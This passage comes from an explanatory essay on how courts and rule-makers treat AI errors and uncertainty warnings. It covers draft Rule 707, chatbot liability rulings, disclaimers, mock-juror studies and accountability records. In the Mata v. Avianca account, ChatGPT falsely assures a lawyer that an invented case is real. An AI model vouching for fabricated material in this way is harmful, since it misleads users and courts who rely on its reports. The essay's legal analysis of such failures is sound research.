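These studies concern release before trial, not sentencing, and neither compared scores that carried written cautions with scores that didn't. The average effect can also be small even if judges become much stricter with some defendants and much more lenient with others. Still, if judges already give a score little weight, a caution can do little to reduce overreliance.

### AI evidence without an expert

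The cautions in *Loomis* were for a judge who would see the score anyway. US federal courts are considering a different approach, in which the judge would keep AI evidence from the jury unless the party offering it first showed it was reliable.

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a judge to find, before an expert testifies, that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. If the expert used an AI system, the judge examines that too. The rule leaves a gap when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives the example of a witness who presents a facial recognition result but only "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

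The committee, which drafts changes to the federal rules of evidence, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 applied the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert. After more than 70 written comments and two hearings, it drafted a new version in 2026. The party offering the evidence would have to establish that it:

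1. will help the judge or jury
2. is based on sufficient facts or data
3. is the product of reliable principles and methods
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

A party offering evidence from an AI system would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

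An explanatory note to the draft lists questions for the judge to consider: whether the training data represented the kind of people involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the system in similar circumstances, whether someone can reproduce or audit its output, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why it works.

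Several of these questions concern the same doubts as the cautions in *Loomis*, including secrecy and the lack of local validation. A Wisconsin judge could see the score while those doubts remained unresolved. Under the draft rule, they could keep the evidence out, so the burden would fall on the party that wanted to use it, and that party would have a reason to pay for the missing tests.

The note also advises judges to exclude, in most cases, results from systems that nobody can explain, but it allows an expert to describe how the developer trained the system and to show through validation studies that it rarely makes mistakes. This is sensible, because an explanation can sound convincing even when the answer is wrong, while a good validation study measures how often the system is wrong. But the study has to cover cases like the one before the court. A system with a very low error rate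 on clear passport photographs could still be unreliable on a dark, blurred image from a security camera.

### For and against Rule 707

Supporters of proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 argue that a party shouldn't be able to avoid the tests for expert evidence by presenting AI output without an expert. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* reports that the college endorsed the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. Without the rule, a party with a weak system might be better off not calling an expert, since the other side would have nobody to question about the system's errors.

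Opponents disagree about whether courts need the rule yet. Furman reports that some commenters saw no current problem, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. A witness at a January 2026 hearing had found no case in which a party offered a generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to papers from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). That finding doesn't necessarily contradict the commenters who said the problem was already occurring, because face recognition and many other systems used in criminal cases aren't generative AI.

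A lack of reported cases is also weak evidence that nothing is going wrong. A dispute appears in a ruling only if someone recognises the evidence as AI output and objects to it. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports litigators' warnings that judges already accept AI evidence at face value, and that the US Justice Department thought the rule would serve little purpose.

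The definition of "machine-generated evidence" caused the widest disagreement. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term covers an ordinary computer printout. The published version made an exception for simple scientific instruments, but the American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, doubted that courts could apply it consistently. It noted that a Google Maps result differs vastly from a reading from a mercury thermometer, which isn't machine-generated at all.

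The new draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, and defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. This clearly excludes the thermometer. A route recommended by Google Maps still seems to fit the definition. However, the rule would apply only to information that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness, and it would not apply to facts that courts can accept without proof.

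Some critics wanted separate standards for machines. One comment quoted in the January hearing papers calls Rule 702 "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" and argues that readers shouldn't have to translate it into terms that fit models and algorithms. A specialised rule could directly require error rates and test conditions. But the same AI output would then face different requirements depending on whether an expert presented it. The committee has tried to avoid this by keeping the familiar standards in the rule and putting the technical questions in the note.

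NACDL (2026), the US association of criminal defence lawyers, welcomed the committee's work but asked it to pause, arguing that a rule affecting people's liberty deserves careful study while the technology is changing so quickly. Some of the harm from delay would fall on these lawyers' own clients if prosecutors can introduce untested AI evidence in the meantime.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, proposes another solution in an article recommended in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026). He would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Bellin writes that no rule now squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. If a person had told the officer this, the statement would usually be hearsay, which courts exclude unless an exception applies.

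The committee thinks the current hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI, because the usual remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and a machine can't be cross-examined. Bellin replies that the rule's exceptions would help judges separate AI evidence they should admit from evidence they should exclude. That seems plausible for some exceptions, such as the one for routine business records, but others depend on human psychology. For example, courts trust a startled person's immediate remarks partly because the speaker had no time to invent a lie, and this reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot.

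Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to seek more public comment until technology and legal experts had examined the new draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee met again in October, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the speed of technological change and how to define AI. In Canada, Ontario is drafting its own rules on AI-generated evidence for civil cases (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

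### From a reliable method to one defendant

Even if the draft became law, a jury could misunderstand evidence that a judge had rightly found reliable. The judge decides whether it is more likely than not that the method is reliable and that the party has applied it properly, while the jury has to decide whether the defendant is the person in the photograph.

In the earlier face search example, a judge could reasonably call one false match per million comparisons a low error rate, although only 32% of the candidates were right. A juror who heard only the false match rate could easily take the match as near-certain proof.

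A careful judge might catch this problem by asking about the size of the database. The judge would have grounds to ask, because the draft rule requires the method to be reliably applied to the facts of the case, and the note covers whether the system was tested in similar circumstances. But the rule wouldn't require anyone to tell the jury what share of such matches is correct.

Instead, the note suggests that the judge consider warning jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This warning applies to every AI system, so it has the same weakness as the fixed notice under a chatbot's answers. It could make jurors more cautious about good and bad evidence alike. A statement such as "of every 100 candidates that searches like this one return, about 32 are the right person" would be more useful, if someone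 had measured the figure.

The committee is more wary of general doubt in its separate draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images. A party could not demand an inquiry just by saying that AI might have produced a video. The party would need evidence sufficient to support a finding that this particular video was fabricated, such as inconsistent timestamps or missing file data. The party offering the video would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee reasons that an unsupported claim of fakery shouldn't make the court and the other party spend time and money proving a recording genuine.

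The draft note to Rule 707 does suggest one way to challenge a particular AI output. Lawyers can't cross-examine a machine, but they could show earlier inconsistencies in its output, as they might with a person's statements. A defence lawyer could, for example, run the same search several times or try slightly different versions of the photograph. The jury would have good reason to doubt the match if the software named a different person each time, but getting the same name every time would show only that the software was consistent.

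## Who is responsible when a warning was given, lost or ignored?

Courts have to decide who is responsible for the harm an AI's errors cause, as well as what evidence of those errors to admit. The developer may never have passed on a warning that the system was uncertain, the company that deployed the system may have dropped or reworded the warning, or the user may have received it and done nothing. In each case it helps to ask who knew about the uncertainty and who could have acted on it. The research on this question comes from a few rulings, mostly by lower courts, and from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

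### When the developer doesn't pass on the doubt

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it disregarded her earlier movements, so it didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The safety operator behind the wheel got an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

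The changing labels were evidence of uncertainty, but the software did not show them to the operator. Uber developed the system and ran the car, so it could have made the car slow down or sound an alert when the labels kept changing. The operator could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching the road, but she was looking at her phone.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for people injured by software to claim against its developer. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

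Suppose a hospital uses software to calculate drug doses. The developer's tests show that it is unreliable for small children, but the screen displays every dose in the same way, and a child is harmed. The directive would affect the claim as follows:

- A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court can consider its instructions and warnings, but the directive's preamble says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.
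- The developer can't use a contract term to exclude its liability to the child.
- If a nurse also failed to check the dose, the developer still owes the child full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital.
- If the injured person was partly at fault, for example an adult who ignored a clear warning about their own dose, the court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.

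A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This would be hard to show if the developer's own test records showed the problem.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover a damaged reputation or money lost through bad advice, both common complaints about chatbots. The preamble says that information is not a product, so courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dangerous advice is a defect in the software or merely wrong information.

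### When the deployer drops or rewords it

Companies have had little success in blaming the chatbots on their websites. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could apply for the reduction after his trip. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the answer linked to a page with the correct rule, which contradicted what the chatbot had said.

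Air Canada argued that it couldn't be held liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed in February 2024. It found that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the answers accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal thought it unreasonable to expect visitors to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $812.02 in total.

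Air Canada knew the right rule and could have tested the chatbot against it. Moffatt could have opened the link, but nothing in the answer gave him a reason to doubt it.

A German clinic appealed more directly to customers' own scepticism. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company behind the clinic because its chatbot had described its two managing directors, both doctors, as medical specialists. In reply to three questions, the chatbot gave them three different specialist titles. The directors held none of these titles, and two of the titles don't exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

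The company argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this argument in May 2026. It said general experience did not show that customers check such answers, and that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans. It added that the company would hardly have chosen a chatbot to talk to customers if they distrusted chatbots.

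The court cited no research for its view of customers, and the survey by Warren and colleagues supports that view only in part. Most AI users in the survey had noticed wrong answers, but people who know that chatbots make mistakes may still not check a particular answer, especially one about a company from that company's own website.

The company also said that an outside contractor had built the chatbot using only correct information from the company's website. The court still held the company responsible. Patients were obviously likely to ask about specialist titles, and after the complaint the company had easily fixed the problem with an instruction to the chatbot and a filter for the German word for "specialist". It could have done the same before launch. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

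DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) sees the two cases as part of a trend towards holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say on their own websites. That may be too broad, since the Canadian tribunal found a lack of reasonable care, while the German case was about ordering a company to stop making false claims. DLA Piper also describes a California law, AB 316, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

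Neither ruling involved a deployer that had received a specific warning from the developer and removed it. Such a deployer would probably be in a weaker position than Air Canada, because the warning would show that the deployer knew about the risk. If the developer had supplied only a general accuracy figure, the two companies could reasonably dispute which of them should have discovered the problem.

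### When the user was warned and didn't act

Courts have been least sympathetic to lawyers who file invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known American ruling, two lawyers submitted a brief that cited fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, but lawyers have to make sure their filings are accurate. The lawyers' decision to stand by the citations after the court questioned them also counted heavily against them.

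The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in court filings. It had passed 500 cases worldwide by late 2025 and has continued to grow. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, and some ended with only a warning, so the total isn't a count of sanctioned lawyers. It also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

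The lawyers in these cases usually had only general warnings that AI can make things up, not a signal that a particular citation was doubtful. It is still fair to expect them to check, because they can look up a citation in an independent source in a few minutes, and their clients and the judge rely on them to check.

An English ruling from June 2025, *Ayinde v Haringey*, extended responsibility beyond the person who signs the document. In one of the two cases the High Court considered together, a solicitor had filed a document with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that don't exist. He had relied on research by his client, who had used AI. The citations reached the court with a solicitor's authority and nothing to show where they came from. The court said the profession already had plenty of guidance on the risks of AI, but that guidance alone was not enough. It called on the heads of law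 firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps, and said future inquiries would examine whether they had.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with an AI

A doctor who receives an AI's warning has a harder decision than a lawyer with a citation, because the warning may be a false alarm. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested how the public would judge such a doctor. According to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, 1,334 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. In some versions an AI had also examined the scan, and in some of these, participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

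The table shows the results for the brain bleed. The second figure comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| What the mock jurors learned | Found the radiologist liable |
|---|---|
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "no bleed" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
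| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants were more likely to find them liable if they had disagreed with the AI. The share who did so rose by 23 percentage points in the brain bleed case and from 63.5% to 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Learning that half of the AI's flags were false alarms eliminated the increase in the brain bleed case, but made less difference in the lung cancer case.

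The mock jurors may not have been right to become more lenient. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, a flagged patient has a 50% chance of a brain bleed, which is a very good reason to look again. The radiologist's own reading lowers that chance, but probably not enough to make a second look pointless. The error rate is also relevant to the radiologist's conduct only if they knew it, or should have known it, when they read the scan. Giving the figure only to the hospital's lawyers would help radiologists in court but wouldn't help them treat patients.

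In a follow-up study, the radiologist again missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who read it twice. So people seem to care whether a doctor responded to a warning, as well as whether the doctor was right.

An earlier experiment found that agreeing with an AI can protect a doctor. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 Americans read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a chemotherapy drug. When the AI recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice. When it recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

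Both experiments suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit has some reason to follow the AI even when their own judgement is better. The size of this effect in court is unknown, because participants read short descriptions and answered alone, while real jurors hear from experts on both sides and discuss the case together.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the people closest to it can take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

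One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators were widely blamed for misjudging the situation, although the designers had given them a misleading signal.

The Tempe crash partly fits the same description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but charged the safety operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the immediate cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter the inattention that automation encourages.

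Elish's argument rests on a few well-chosen cases and doesn't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. It also seems to describe criminal and professional punishment better than claims for compensation. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and the companies lost the airline and clinic cases. People seeking compensation usually have good reason to pursue the organisation because it has more money than its staff.

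One reply to Elish is that some people near the system are there to catch its mistakes. Society gives lawyers and doctors authority, status and pay partly because they accept responsibility for their judgement. If they could blame the software for every error, they would have less reason to check it, and their clients and patients would be worse off.

The two positions are compatible if the duty to check depends on having a real chance to do so. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, sets out this condition for people who supervise AI agents in computer security, saying they need the authority, evidence, time and interface to act. Without these, Dykstra says, the supervisor becomes a "liability sink", who is held responsible without being able to understand or challenge what the system does.

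A lawyer with a list of citations to check normally meets all of those conditions. The safety operator in Tempe had the authority to brake and a clear view of the road, but the software gave her no useful signal and the job made it hard to stay alert. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but this doesn't excuse Uber for relying on her attention as the main safeguard.

### Can a general disclaimer transfer responsibility?

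The ruling most favourable to disclaimers is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes the court's three separate reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. The court based the first reason partly on OpenAI's repeated disclaimers that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

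But Riehl had much more than a general disclaimer. He knew from experience that ChatGPT's answers can be made up, and he was on the board of the group involved in the accusation. According to the American Enterprise Institute, he had also received warnings in the chat that ChatGPT couldn't open the link he had given it and had no information about the period when the suit was filed. These warnings applied directly to the answer he was about to receive. Within about 90 minutes, he knew that the accusation was false.

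The case therefore offers little guidance on a reader who sees only a line of small print. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, also doubts that, as people come to trust AI more and use it for serious decisions, courts will continue to give disclaimers the same weight.

A German court was much less receptive to a similar argument. In LG München I (2026), the Regional Court of Munich considered the AI-written summaries that Google displays above its search results. One summary linked two publishers to scams run by unrelated companies. Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and could check the linked sources. The court replied that whoever makes a statement can still be liable for it even if others can disprove it. The summary was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so users had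 no particular reason to check it.

The court found no warning in the summary, so it didn't have to decide whether a visible one would have helped Google. The ruling was also a temporary order, and Google said in June that it wasn't yet final, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). But Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have reasoned similarly.

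The German and American results differ partly because the claimants needed to prove different things. Walters had to show that OpenAI was at fault, while the publishers wanted an order to stop the false statements, which in Germany doesn't require fault. The Georgia court also considered one unusually well-informed reader, while the Munich court considered ordinary users.

In both cases, the answer harmed someone other than the person who read it. A reader may accept the risk of being misled by a chatbot, but Walters and the publishers had accepted no such risk. A disclaimer can protect them only by stopping readers from believing or repeating the false statement.

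A general disclaimer is a poor way to divide the work of checking, even when the user is the one at risk. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and each takes six minutes to check. A user who takes the disclaimer seriously has to spend ten hours checking them all to find the ten errors. If the assistant instead flagged 20 doubtful answers that included eight of the errors, the user could find those eight in two hours.

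| What the user receives | Answers to check | Time needed | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general disclaimer | 100 | 10 hours | 10 |
| Flags on doubtful answers | 20 | 2 hours | 8 |

A user who has only the disclaimer must either check everything, which takes up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, or accept the risk of errors without knowing where they are. The Munich court similarly reasoned that Google's summaries would lose much of their value if everyone treated them as unreliable and checked every link. A company can't fairly advertise that its product saves time and then blame users for not spending that time on checking.

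There is a reasonable case for giving developers some protection. The Georgia court feared that OpenAI couldn't operate ChatGPT if it were liable for every mistake regardless of the care it took. Users also know things that the developer doesn't, such as whether an answer will settle a bet or determine the dose of a drug. A specific signal also never catches every error. In the example, the developer flags eight errors out of ten, so a user who trusts the flags will miss two. It would be harsh to punish that developer when a competitor flags none.

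A general disclaimer seems fair when the user is the only person at risk, can check the answer easily and has been told plainly what the system is bad at. It is hardest to defend when the developer has a usable signal about which answers are doubtful and doesn't share it. The developer then knows more than the user about where the errors are likely to be, yet expects the user to find them. A court could take this into account by examining the developer's own tests and scores as well as the wording of the disclaimer.

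### A record that names an owner

It is easier to assign responsibility fairly if someone has recorded who knew what. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* observes that a component that passes on a decision also passes on "operational responsibility" for it, but software can't explain itself to a court or pay compensation. Dykstra argues that organisations have to make people responsible deliberately, because an agent's "approval" doesn't make anyone responsible by itself.

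Dykstra accepts that nobody fully understands a complex AI system and proposes six conditions for using one accountably:

- The organisation states what a claim covers and what it assumes.
- People can inspect the evidence independently of the system that made the claim.
- A named person or role is responsible for accepting the evidence and the remaining uncertainty.
- The record shows what is still unknown.
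- The people who receive the information can act on it.
- Someone keeps it up to date as the system changes.

The imaginary policy assistant that warned an employee about a contractor's laptop shows how this could work. A record attached to its warning might contain the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant can't confirm that the employee may approve the laptop |
| Basis | The search found rules for employees but none for contractors |
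| Limits | The search covered only the current travel budget policy |
| Still unknown | Whether the company has a rule for contractors |
| Owner | The head of purchasing |
| Action | The employee asks the owner before approving |
| Expires | When the policy or the search software changes |

This record would show an auditor that the immediate problem was a missing rule rather than an unreliable assistant, which a count of warnings alone would not show. If the employee approved the laptop anyway, the record would also show that they had received the warning and what they had been asked to do.

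Dykstra adds that the agent whose work is under review shouldn't control the record, because it would be vouching for itself. Organisations could test the arrangement by deliberately changing something, such as a software component, and measuring how long the system takes to detect that earlier evidence no longer applies. Dykstra hasn't tested whether the proposed framework reduces errors or leads to fairer decisions about blame.

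It also has no cost estimate. Software could fill in most of the fields automatically, so the main expense would probably be the owner's time. Suppose an assistant answers 5,000 questions a day and 2% of the answers need a five-minute decision from an owner. Those decisions would take about eight hours a day, the work of one full-time employee. If every answer needed a decision, the work would require more than 50 employees. The cost therefore depends heavily on how accurately the system's signals identify the cases that need attention. Retesting the system after each update would cost extra.

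Organisations may worry more about liability, because a record of a known weakness is useful to anyone who sues. Dykstra warns that liability gives organisations a reason to write down less. The Product Liability Directive partly counters that incentive. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. This discourages companies from hiding records but does less to encourage them to create records. A legal duty to keep records, at least for high-stakes uses, would do more to ensure that they exist.

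Naming an owner can also create a new crumple zone. If the head of purchasing receives 100 warnings a day and has no time to read them or power to change the assistant, the record makes it easy to blame them for a failure they couldn't have prevented. The owner needs time to investigate warnings and authority to restrict the system, and the record should show who decided how much time and authority they got.
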